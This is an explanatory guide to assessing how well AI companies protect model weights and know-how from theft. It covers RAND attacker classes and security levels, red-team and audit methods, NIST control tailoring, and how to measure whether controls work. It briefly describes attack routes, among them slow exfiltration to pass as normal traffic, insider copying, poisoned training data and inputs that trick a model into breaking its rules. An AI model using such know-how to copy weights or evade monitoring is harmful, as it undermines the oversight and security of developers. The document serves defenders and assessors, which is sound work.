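# Assessing how well an AI organisation protects its models from theft and copying: checklists, red-team tests and evidence

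## What is being protected, and from whom

A security assessment of an AI organisation is a structured check of how hard it would be to steal or copy its models. The assessor may work for the organisation, a security firm or a government. Some assessments consist of a list of questions and a review of documents, while others include a staged attack on the live organisation. Every assessor has to know what a thief would want and which thieves the organisation hopes to stop.

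Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including AI company staff and national security officials, for a study of how to protect a model's weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to know-how, with 20 experts.

### The assets

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Producing them is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Running a stolen copy is cheap. The thief needs the model's architecture (its structure before training starts), which may be deducible from the weights, and enough computing power to generate answers, which RAND estimated in 2024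 would cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. After that, nobody monitors how the copy is used, and it can't be recalled. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

*Algorithmic insights* are know-how that makes models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for designing a model, curating its training data, improving it after the main training run, running it faster and getting better answers out of it. They exclude the weights, the raw data and anything already public. Such know-how can greatly reduce computing costs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms,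 a nearly threefold gain each year.

A model's *behaviour* is also an asset, and the organisation exposes it whenever it serves customers. Customers typically use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send questions and receive answers. Someone who collects enough answers can try to work out the model's parameters or abilities from them, which is called *model extraction*. In practice, this mostly takes the form of *distillation*, which means training another model on the answers.

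*Credentials*, such as passwords and access keys, matter mainly because they open the other three: the server that holds the weights, the document store that holds the research notes, and the account that can query the model. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the use of exposed credentials as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. They gave the same rating to exploiting misconfigured systems and to social engineering (tricking staff into giving access). These attacks need little skill because they rely mainly on defenders' mistakes.

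### Three ways to lose a model

*Weight theft* means taking a copy of the weight files. The defender has an advantage because the files are very large, already terabytes for the leading models of 2024, and need to be stored in only a few places. A thief who limits the transfer to 10 megabits a second, to try to pass for ordinary traffic, needs more than nine days to move one terabyte. Most people who work with the weights never need to read the files. So an organisation can keep the weights on a handful of monitored servers, let staff use them only through software that runs the model without releasing the weights, and cap the rate at which any data leaves.

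These measures do little against extraction, because the extractor works from the model's answers and doesn't need access to its files. A company could secure its data centre perfectly and still send millions of answers a day to customers. It can limit how many queries each set of credentials may make, and look for customers whose questions resemble systematic harvesting. The experts in RAND's 2024 study were unsure how well an attacker could do by this route, and most agreed only that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was large.

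Leaked know-how is the hardest loss to contain. The same insight may exist in code, on a slide and in three researchers' memories, and it can leak from any of them. Some of the most valuable insights are also small enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in the 2025 workshop behind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak. The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete piece of it and nobody holds everything. The other defences mostly concern staff, including how the organisation screens new hires, what it lets people say at conferences and how it handles departures.

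Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in what they give the thief. Weights provide a working model immediately. An insight lets the thief build better models over many generations, but only with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these would have to sell the insight on. The two categories also overlap, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so an organisation that protects its insights well but its weights badly risks losing its weights and some of its insights.

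### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each class has a matching *security level*, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can withstand it. The 2026 study keeps the same classes.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Head start | Matching level |
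|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: likely thwarts such attempts |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer means but real access | SL3: likely thwarts them |
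| OC4 | Leading state institution, routine operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: likely thwarts most |
| OC5 | Top state, highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The budgets understate what attackers in the upper classes can do. Ten million dollars spread across 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which covers little beyond salaries. A state's main advantage is the tools and access it already has and can reuse, so one more operation costs it little extra.

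RAND puts criminal gangs and disgruntled senior researchers in the same class, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark contains both sets of measures, so an assessor who finds strong defences against outside hackers has covered only part of SL3 and should assess defences against insiders separately.

In the last column, RAND is also less confident about the top level, saying that SL1 to SL4 will "likely" work but that SL5 only plausibly will. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets out draft requirements for SL5, keeps the word "plausibly".

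An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the class of attacker. When RAND (2024) announced the weights study, it gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the layers of software on which a model trains and runs. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success, while the most sophisticated state would have more than 80 per cent.

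RAND's scoring rules count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker a real step closer to the weights, even if many steps remain, and they assume the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protections. A company at SL3 should be a harder target, and a theft takes several such successes in a row, so the second figure is not a state's chance of getting the model.

The amateur's figure can understate the risk, because it describes only one operation. If ten amateurs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are less independent, since amateurs tend to try the same known flaws and all fail together when those flaws are absent. Still, an organisation that attracts constant low-grade attacks should not be much reassured by a low chance of success per attempt.

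All these scores are expert judgements, rounded to what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, where public evidence is thin because most state operations never become public. RAND thinks its scores may be too low for this reason. It also assumes that the state attacker is foreign and acting in secret, and warns that organisations would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

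A security level is meaningful only for a specified asset, so "We are at SL3" is an incomplete statement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define separate *insight security levels* in addition to those for weights, and consider it reasonable for a company to aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. The levels are benchmarks, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since made SL3 more concrete by specifying 262 controls, or safeguards. People now also use the scale as a rating. In early December 2026, unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

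### Checklist, audit, penetration test, red team

People often use these four words interchangeably. Suppose an engineer copied a model's weights to a test server, finished the experiment and forgot about the copy. Whether anyone finds it depends a good deal on which kind of examination the organisation has bought.

A *checklist* is a set of questions about controls. An assessor who works through one will find a forgotten copy of the weights only if the list asks about stray copies and the assessor checks the answer. An organisation that has forgotten a copy will still answer yes to "Do you control copies of the weights?" NIST, the US standards agency, says in the draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) that control assessments "are not about checklists" or simple pass/fail results. They should establish whether a control is in place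 correctly, operates as intended and produces the outcome that the organisation wanted. A checklist gives good coverage because everybody gets the same questions and none are skipped, but it misses any route that its writers did not think of.

NIST's glossary defines an *audit* as a systematic, independent and documented process for judging how far an organisation meets set criteria, though the organisation may run the audit itself. An auditor who compared the list of approved copies with storage records might well notice the extra copy on the test server. But if the criteria cover only production servers, the auditor won't check the test server and the organisation passes. An audit is also limited by what the auditor gets to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, distinguishes degrees of assurance by this access. At the lowest degree, the auditor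 typically has a few weeks, API access to several versions of a model and a little non-public information. That auditor would be unlikely to find a forgotten server. The next degree takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews, training logs and records of past incidents.

In a *penetration test*, specialists try to break in. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it to a health check at the doctor's, which finds high blood pressure in time to treat it. Testers whose brief includes the test server would probably get into it and show that the weakness is real, which a document review cannot do. But a penetration test often covers one system in isolation. The relevant NIST control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, refers to resistance to attackers "within specified constraints", such as time,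 resources and skills. Two weeks of work by two testers can suggest that an OC2 attacker would struggle, but it provides no evidence about an OC4 attacker.

A *red-team exercise* gives the testers a goal, such as "obtain the weights", and lets them choose how to reach it. NIST's glossary entry for *red team exercise* describes it as a simulated adversarial attempt under real-world conditions. The European Central Bank has the most developed public rules for these exercises, written for banks and other financial firms. Under its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the testers imitate specific real attackers on live systems, and only a small control team inside the organisation knows about the test, so it also measures whether the security staff notice the attack and how they respond. A red team might phish an employee, find a password in an old chat message and use it to reach the forgotten server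 because that is the easiest way to the weights, a series of steps that testing a single system would not connect.

A red team may not find every weakness. Once it has stolen the weights from one forgotten server, it has reached its goal and may not notice a second. If it fails, the organisation learns only that this team could not get through in the time it had. These tests can also crash live systems or expose data, and they are expensive enough that the ECB treats one every three years as normal. The ECB does not issue a pass or fail.

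An assessor therefore does best to build some of the stronger methods into the checklist itself. Published lists of controls often stop short of that. In a guide to securing AI systems, RAND has an entry numbered MW.ACA-1: "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." Beside it stand the threats that it reduces and the reason for having it. For an assessment, the entry would also need the evidence to ask for, a test, and the result that counts as a pass. For the forgotten copy, an item in that fuller form could look like this:

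| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the organisation know every place where a copy of the weights exists, and would it notice a new one? |
| Loss and route | Weight theft, through an additional, less secure copy |
| Level | SL2 and above; RAND's SL2 benchmark includes monitoring of weight copies across the network |
| Evidence to ask for | The current inventory of copies, with an owner and a reason for each; the logs of recent copying; the name of whoever approves a new copy. A written policy alone does not count. |
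| Test | The assessor searches storage, backups and test machines without using the inventory. With the consent of a senior manager, and without telling the security staff, the assessor then copies a canary (a harmless decoy file that should raise an alarm when someone moves it) to an unapproved server. |
| Pass | The search turns up no copy that the inventory lacks, and the security staff notice the decoy and trace it within a time limit fixed before the test. |

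## How a checklist is built from security frameworks

Before anyone could write the question, the test and the pass mark for the item about the forgotten copy, someone had to list the ways of getting at a model, judge which attackers could use each one, choose safeguards that would stop them, and adapt those safeguards to the way AI companies work. An assessor who knows how those steps were done can tell which attack an item guards against and how far to trust the security level printed beside it.

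### Listing the attack vectors

An *attack vector* is one distinct way to gain access to a protected asset. RAND's 2024 study of model weights identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied all 38 to know-how and added six.

| Category | From the weights list | Added for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | |
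| Undermining the access control system | 2 | |
| Bypassing access control altogether | 2 | |
| AI-specific attacks | 4 | Poisoned training data that later makes a model leak know-how |
| Human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people) | 5 | Former employees; drawing staff out in conversation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 7 | Surveillance from outside; surveillance from inside |
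| Unauthorised physical access | 8 | Shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen) |
| Supply chain | 4 | |

A candidate attack vector had to meet five criteria to enter the list. It had to bring the attacker directly closer to the know-how, be feasible or have evidence behind it, and call for different defences from the other vectors. It also had to be new or need changing from its form in the weights study, and security professionals had to be able to tell it apart from the rest. For example, someone who reads a laptop screen on a train can't copy terabytes of weights but might well learn a training recipe. A privacy filter helps against this but not against a stolen password, so shoulder surfing has its own entry.

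The requirement for different defences is the most useful part of the test for a checklist writer. If every vector needs some defence of its own, the checklist should have at least one item for each vector, and anyone can find the gaps by comparing it with the list of vectors.

The catalogue's compilers acknowledge its limits. It is not exhaustive, and it groups vectors inconsistently, some by target, some by method and others by the access the attacker needs. Each vector is also a single technique, so a checklist built vector by vector provides little evidence of how well the defences hold up against a sequence of attacks.

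Assessors can check RAND's catalogue against other public lists. The nonprofit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) publishes lists of common security risks, with separate ones for APIs, machine learning and applications built on language models. These lists are useful mainly because they cover ordinary software flaws as well as AI-specific ones. The RAND guide that contains entry MW.ACA-1 shows which OWASP threats each of its 19 controls for weights reduces. For example, it links a central inventory of models to an API risk called "Improper Inventory Management", which is not specific to AI.

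However, 16 of those 19 OWASP controls cite the same threat, "Model Theft", so the label doesn't show an assessor which route a thief would take. One of the 16 is the advice to back up the weights regularly, which the guide describes as helping to prevent theft. A backup protects against loss, but it is also one more copy to steal, and RAND's catalogue lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a vector. The checklist item on backups should therefore cover how well the organisation protects them as well as whether they exist. A checklist that cites OWASP should also give the edition, because the guide uses an older numbering and the 2025 list for language-model applications has no separate entry for model theft.

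MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS arranges techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, from early reconnaissance to taking data out, and includes case studies, so it is useful for planning tests that follow a whole attack. Each technique has an identifier that checklists and red-team reports can both use, which avoids ambiguity.

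### Judging which attackers can use each vector

In a plain list of attacks, a military takeover counts the same as reading a password off a sticky note. To sort the attacks into security levels, someone has to judge which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

For the know-how study, 20 experts made those judgements. They filled in worksheets in advance. Ten then met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, while the other ten took part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. For every vector, the experts answered yes or no to whether the attack was feasible and whether defences could mitigate it. The researchers added up the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences, and called the result a *gap score*.

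In an invented example, 16 of the 20 experts think a crime syndicate could carry out a certain attack, and eight think the measures drafted for level 3 would stop it. If votes convert linearly to the five-point scale, from 1 for no votes to 5 for all 20, the attacker scores 4.2 and the defence 2.6. The gap of 1.6 in the attacker's favour suggests that the draft level is too weak. If only two experts thought the attack feasible and 18 trusted the defence, the scores would be 1.4 and 4.6, and the level would probably be stricter than necessary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used their gap scores to adjust the levels. They then asked the participants, and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, to look for missing, redundant or misplaced entries.

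The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, like those for weights, and neither RAND study compares how often organisations at levels 2 and 3 lose their models. Such figures would be very hard to collect, because few organisations build leading models and victims may never discover a theft. Meeting SL3 means having the measures that experts expected to stop a crime syndicate or an insider.

A weakness of the yes-or-no method is that it records how many experts think an attack can succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. If all 20 experts put the odds at 60 per cent, they would probably all answer yes, just as they would at 95 per cent. Both attacks would get the top score of 5, so that score doesn't mean an attack nearly always works.

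The same people also supply both sides of the gap score. If they overrate a popular safeguard, the score can show no gap where one exists, and the method would not expose the error because it included no test attacks. The ratings depend on the mix of experts too. Four were security engineers and four were security leaders, while only one had a background in supply-chain attacks and one in AI research. Yet attacks through the software supply chain were among those that scored highly for every class of attacker. That rating may well be right, given how much open-source software AI development uses, but it mostly reflects the views of people with other specialisms.

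The experts' backgrounds also shaped what they wanted in the upper levels. Some with careers in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The experts agreed much more about levels 1 and 2, so few are likely to defend an organisation that lacks a level 2 measure. A missing level 4 measure is more open to argument, and the assessor should hear the organisation's reasons before marking it as a failure.

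### Choosing the controls

Most frameworks take their controls from an existing catalogue, usually NIST's Special Publication 800-53. It contains hundreds of security and privacy controls, grouped into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and SR for supply chain risk. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to or strengthens a basic control. NIST wrote the controls to fit any kind of system, so many have blanks that each organisation fills in. AC-7, for instance, protects against password guessing by limiting consecutive failed logins, and the organisation decides how many failures to allow.

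RAND's SL3 framework, published in August 2026, sets 262 controls, all adapted from SP 800-53, against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. That is about eight and a half controls per vector, and the true number is probably higher because one control can help against several vectors. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. The 2024 study had singled out seven priorities for AI companies, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. None of the seven was in wide use at the time. The 262 controls are much closer than the seven priorities to a list that an assessor can check item by item.

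Scoring a long checklist as a percentage can mislead badly. An organisation with 236 of the 262 controls could report 90 per cent. If the 26 missing controls are scattered, most vectors still have several working defences. But three vectors have about 26 controls between them on average, so the gaps could instead leave three vectors almost undefended, such as bribed staff, tampered software and stolen laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that any one vector can lead to a loss on its own, which is why they define every level as a bundle of measures. An assessor should therefore report results by vector, and treat a vector with no working control as a serious finding whatever the total.

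A checklist can also miss measures that a framework assumes but does not list. The levels for know-how are cumulative, and each also includes the measures from the matching level for weights. The published overview of level 1 for know-how lists only four measures, among them disabling macros (small programs inside documents) by default. A checklist copied from that overview would cover macros but omit multi-factor login, which level 1 takes from the weights study. The checklist writer has to go back through the lower levels and the parent framework and include the basic measures explicitly.

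MITRE has done some of this matching for AI. Its *SAFE-AI* report, available on the ATLAS site, gives guidance on securing AI systems with the controls in SP 800-53. The report is mainly for US federal agencies, which generally follow a risk process that draws on the same controls.

NIST's SP 800-218A helps an assessor decide what to protect. It extends NIST's guidance on secure software development to generative AI, identifies the model artefacts that are critical for security, and gives good practices for securing them. An assessor can use it to check that the asset list isn't limited to the finished weights file. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the agency wants to map the SP 800-53 controls to these artefacts and practices if it has the resources. Until it does, assessors have to do the mapping themselves.

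### Tailoring the controls to AI work

A catalogue written for computer systems in general needs adapting before it fits a company that trains models. The usual tool is an *overlay*, a document that selects the relevant controls from the catalogue and changes them to suit a particular setting. NIST says an overlay can modify a control, add guidance for a specific application and fill in details that the control leaves blank.

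The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. They give three reasons for this format: high-security organisations already use and trust SP 800-53, they can adopt an overlay easily, and an overlay shows exactly what SL5 adds to existing requirements. Most entries print NIST's control word for word, followed by any values for its blanks and then by guidance specific to SL5. The draft covers ten control families.

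One of its entries, AC-4(15), shows both the use of tailoring and a limit to it. The control requires an organisation to examine information that crosses between security domains and block anything "unsanctioned", a term the organisation must define. NIST's explanation mentions malicious code and information unsuitable for release. Thiergart and colleagues define it as content meant to attack an AI model, including poisoned training data and inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules. That is a sensible adaptation, since a model can be harmed by what it reads in a way that a payroll system cannot. But according to the standard, nobody yet knows how to detect such content reliably when the attacker is sophisticated. A checklist can include the control, but every organisation would currently fail it if the pass mark for SL5 were set honestly. It is more useful for the assessor to record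 the share of test attacks that the screening catches than to give a pass for having a screening tool.

The draft is also deliberately incomplete. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, and states that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Its building requirements have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so they are in a separate section that draws on US intelligence standards for secure facilities. A checklist based only on the overlay would cover doors and network links in detail but miss much of the routine security that the rest depends on.

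NIST is writing overlays specifically for AI. Its concept paper of August 2025 called them Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and the project became COSIS on 20 October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST did not change documents it had already published, so both names will appear in assessments for some time.

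The project is much less advanced than RAND's work. In an annotated outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) proposed five volumes:

- NISTIR 8605, an overview of the method
- 8605A, on predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify)
- 8605B, on generative AI
- 8605C, on security controls for AI developers
- 8605D, on AI agents

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, more drafts through 2026 and 2027, and final versions in 2027 if resources allow. As of the 20 October update, the only announcement on the project's website since the January outline is the new name. The developers' volume, which matters most for protecting a model from theft, is therefore still only planned.

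According to the outline, NIST intends to derive its controls by mapping the attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to SP 800-53, setting aside the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailoring the rest to each use. The sample entries are for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants, but they include SC-7(10), a control against taking data out of a network. An assessor of model-weight security would also want this control.

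This derivation differs from RAND's in two ways that matter for theft. It doesn't sort attacks by who could carry them out, so it produces no graded security levels. It also assumes that the AI system is "moderate impact" and that the organisation has already implemented NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for such systems. NIST defines moderate impact as serious harm from a loss, and high impact as severe or catastrophic harm. The weights of a leading model plausibly belong in the high-impact class. SL5, by comparison, is meant to build on baselines for classified and other high-impact government systems. NIST has asked for comments on its assumption, which may well change before the developers' volume appears.

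### Writing an item that can fail

A tailored control still has to be turned into a checklist item, like the one for the forgotten copy. In *Threats & Controls*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, requires a similar step before any security policy takes effect. The policy needs objectives that address known threats, and each objective needs clear requirements for assessing it.

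Controls from a catalogue are often too big to be single checklist items. GitLab, a software company that runs a platform for writing and storing code, found this out through its own audits. It had moved from another framework to SP 800-53 because it wanted authorisation to sell cloud services to the US government (GitLab, 2026). The account management control, AC-2, has 12 lettered parts, which cover who may have an account, who approves it, who monitors it, how often someone reviews it and what happens when a person leaves. GitLab concluded that this "all-encompassing" control matched neither the way its teams worked nor the way auditors assessed them, and split it into about six smaller controls. It adapted so many others that it eventually wrote its own framework. According to the GitLab handbook, the custom version will keep its links to the outside standards, so the company can still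 show an auditor which requirement each control serves.

Suppose a company approves every new account carefully but takes three weeks to close the accounts of people who have left. An assessor asked whether it complies with AC-2 would have to write "mostly". If the control is split into parts, the same evidence shows that the company clearly passes on approvals and clearly fails on departures. The failure matters because RAND's experts rated former employees as a feasible route for every class of attacker. Each small item also has one owner, who can fix it.

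A two-person rule might read "two people must approve access to weights". The nearest control in SP 800-53 is AC-3(2), *Dual Authorization*, which requires two authorised people to approve whichever commands or actions the organisation chooses. The SL5 draft also leaves that choice open, but it emphasises protected models and their encryption keys, and it requires at least one of the two approvers for weight operations to hold the highest internal clearance. An organisation could choose only "deleting a model", meet the wording of AC-3(2), and still let one engineer copy the weights alone. The checklist item therefore has to list the actions that need two approvals.

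| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Asset | The weights of every model at the level under assessment, in every copy, including backups |
| Vector | An employee with genuine access who copies the files alone, whether for money, under pressure or out of resentment; an outsider with one stolen staff credential |
| Question | Can any one person or account read, copy or decrypt the weights unless a second human being has approved that request, or has approved the software that makes it? |
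| Evidence | A list of every route by which people or software can read the weights; the settings that enforce approval on each route; three months of storage logs and approval records. A policy document alone does not count. |
| Test | The assessor puts a canary under the same rules as the weights. With a senior manager's consent, an engineer who has ordinary access tries to copy it by each route, first without asking anyone and then by approving the request from a second account. The assessor also matches the storage logs against the approval records. |
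| Pass mark | Every solo attempt fails and leaves a record. Every logged read matches an earlier approval by a different human being. |
| Sign of failure | A read with no approval; an approval dated after the copy; an automated account or AI agent acting as the second person |

The clause about software is there because the systems that answer customers load the weights routinely, and no one could approve each load. Two people can instead approve the deployment once, and the logs should then show that only the approved software used that permission. Without the clause, the organisation would fail the check because of its normal operations, and the assessor would probably end up accepting all automated reads, including any that a thief might set up.

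Even this item covers only part of the two-person rule. An administrator who can single-handedly switch off the approval requirement can defeat the rule, so the right to change it needs its own item and test. Emergency access needs them too. NIST warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when safety demands an immediate response, and an organisation may reasonably keep an override for that purpose. The evidence for this item is a record of each use and of who reviewed it afterwards. If the record shows weekly use, staff are treating the override as a normal way to get access.

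Two-person approval can't prevent collusion if the same pair always work together, so another item is whether the organisation rotates the duty, as NIST suggests organisations consider. The assessor can check this in the approval records. The last item is whether approvers actually read the requests. The assessor can submit several that should be refused, such as a request to copy the weights for a project that ended months ago, and count how many are approved. Approvals that routinely arrive within seconds also suggest that nobody is reading the requests.

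## What shows that a control works

The item on the two-person rule requires settings, logs and a staged attempt to copy a decoy. It requires all three because a company can have a good policy but bad settings, good settings that an administrator later switched off, or clean logs from months when nobody tried to steal anything. An assessor has to know how much weight to give each piece of evidence and how many staged attempts are enough.

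### Grades of evidence

SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing the controls in its catalogue, gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. NIST uses the same methods in SP 800-172A, which covers sensitive government information that contractors hold. Pillitteri and Ross (2026) completed the current revision, *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, in May, replacing the 2022 edition. It is relevant here because the requirements it covers are meant to protect against attackers of the kind that states employ.

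In their September draft, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) define three methods. Examining means reviewing or analysing documents, mechanisms or activities. Interviewing means holding discussions with people. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. The table matches these methods to five grades of evidence, from weak to strong.

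| Evidence | For the two-person rule | Method | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A signed document requires two approvals | Examine documents | Nobody follows it |
| The control is configured everywhere it should be | Every system that holds weights demands a second approval | Examine settings | An administrator can switch it off, or the setting doesn't do what its name suggests |
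| It has operated over time | Months of logs in which every read matches an approval | Examine logs, interview approvers | Nobody tried to get round it |
| It withstood a realistic attempt | Skilled testers with an engineer's account fail to copy a decoy | Test | Better testers might succeed, or some other control may have stopped these |
| Attackers fail, or pay more, because of it | The same testers succeed with the rule off, and fail or need weeks longer with it on | Test, with and without the control | A stronger attacker might not be slowed at all |

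An assessor with strong evidence still needs the weaker kinds. If testers fail to get past the rule on one storage system, their test doesn't show whether the other 40 are protected, so the assessor has to see the settings on those too.

Tests of a control vary widely in effort. A tester who tries to copy a file and confirms that the system requires a second approval has tested the mechanism in NIST's sense, but a thief would look for a route that doesn't require one. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older edition of the catalogue, grades the depth and coverage of each method as basic, focused or comprehensive. A basic review of a document looks for the required content and obvious errors, and basic coverage means a representative sample. If a report describes a control only as "tested", it is therefore worth asking how thorough the test was and how many systems it covered.

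NIST's draft leaves most decisions about evidence to the assessor. In its procedure for two-person approval, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined which actions need approval from two people and whether the system enforces this. The draft lists documents, people and mechanisms to choose from, and states that no particular number of methods is expected. An assessor could therefore reach a finding of "satisfied" after looking at a settings page and having a conversation.

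The draft's procedure for penetration testing provides even weaker evidence about theft. It checks whether the organisation has set a testing frequency, chosen the systems to test and carried out the tests. A company could pass these checks even if its testers stole the weights every year, although the draft's other requirements might catch the problem. The checklist item should cover what the testers achieved and whether a retest confirmed the repairs.

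The revised requirements help in one respect. NIST says it has mapped them to their effects on the adversary, so an assessor can look up what a requirement should do to an attacker and test for that. NIST added 80 requirements and withdrew 12, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

Ross and Pillitteri also describe an *assurance case*, which is evidence arranged into an argument that a claim about a system is true. In their procedures, the claim is compliance. A better claim for an AI organisation, and one that policies alone could not support, would be that an OC3 attacker with one employee's credentials cannot copy the weights before the security staff stop the attack.

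Evidence also goes out of date. Another commentary on Mondaq points out that a buyer may receive an auditor's report on a supplier's controls six months or more after the period it covers, and that a penetration test reflects the systems only on the day of the test. Frequent automated checks that compare actual settings with the intended ones help keep evidence about configuration current, and NIST's IR 8011 series covers how to build them. Such checks are less useful for showing whether a control would stop an attack, because a setting can be exactly as intended and still be inadequate.

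### Five measures

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) separates measures of implementation, effectiveness, efficiency (here meaning timeliness) and impact. Its impact measures count the defender's costs and benefits. For theft, the attacker's costs matter as well.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Places where the control works, divided by places where it should | Taking the list of places from the organisation's own inventory |
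| Bypass rate | Realistic attempts that got past the control, divided by all realistic attempts | Leaving out who made the attempts |
| Time to detection | From the attacker's first action to the first alarm that someone acts on | Averaging only the attempts that somebody noticed |
| Time to containment | From that alarm until the attacker can do nothing more | Stopping the clock when someone opens a ticket |
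| Cost to the attacker | Extra days, money, tools or access that the control forces on the attacker | Reporting the increase without saying which attackers it would stop |

Averages can hide the gap a thief would use. Suppose the two-person rule covers 38 of 40 storage systems, or 95 per cent, and stops 98 per cent of attempts where it is in place. A thief who picks a system at random gets through about 7 per cent of the time, but one who finds either unprotected system gets through every time. The assessor should name the two systems in the report as well as giving the percentage.

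A report of average detection time should also give the share of attempts detected, because the average leaves out attempts that nobody noticed. If security staff notice six of ten attempts after 20 minutes on average and miss the other four, reporting only the 20-minute average is accurate but badly misleading.

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how long the theft takes. If a thief copies a one-terabyte file over nine days to pass for ordinary traffic, and the staff take two days to notice and another day to cut the connection, the thief gets about a third of the file. At one gigabit a second, copying the whole file takes a little over two hours, so the same three-day response would come too late to stop any of it.

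A control that makes an attack take more work should likewise be judged by whether it puts the attack beyond the means of the attacker class that the organisation says it can stop. Suppose a test shows that a control raises the work needed to copy a decoy from two days to 15. That increase of more than sevenfold would probably defeat an OC1 amateur, who has several days, but not an OC2 professional, who has several weeks.

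Schroeder and colleagues recommend recording each measure's formula, target, data source and date and, where possible, having someone other than the information's owner collect it. They also want measurements to be repeatable under identical conditions. Coverage is easy to measure this way, but a bypass rate is hard to because testers learn from each attempt.

### What a clean test proves

If testers try 20 times to bypass a control and fail every time, the observed bypass rate is zero, but the true rate could be a good deal higher.

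If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is fairly large.

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the bypass rate | The 3/*n* shortcut |
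|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

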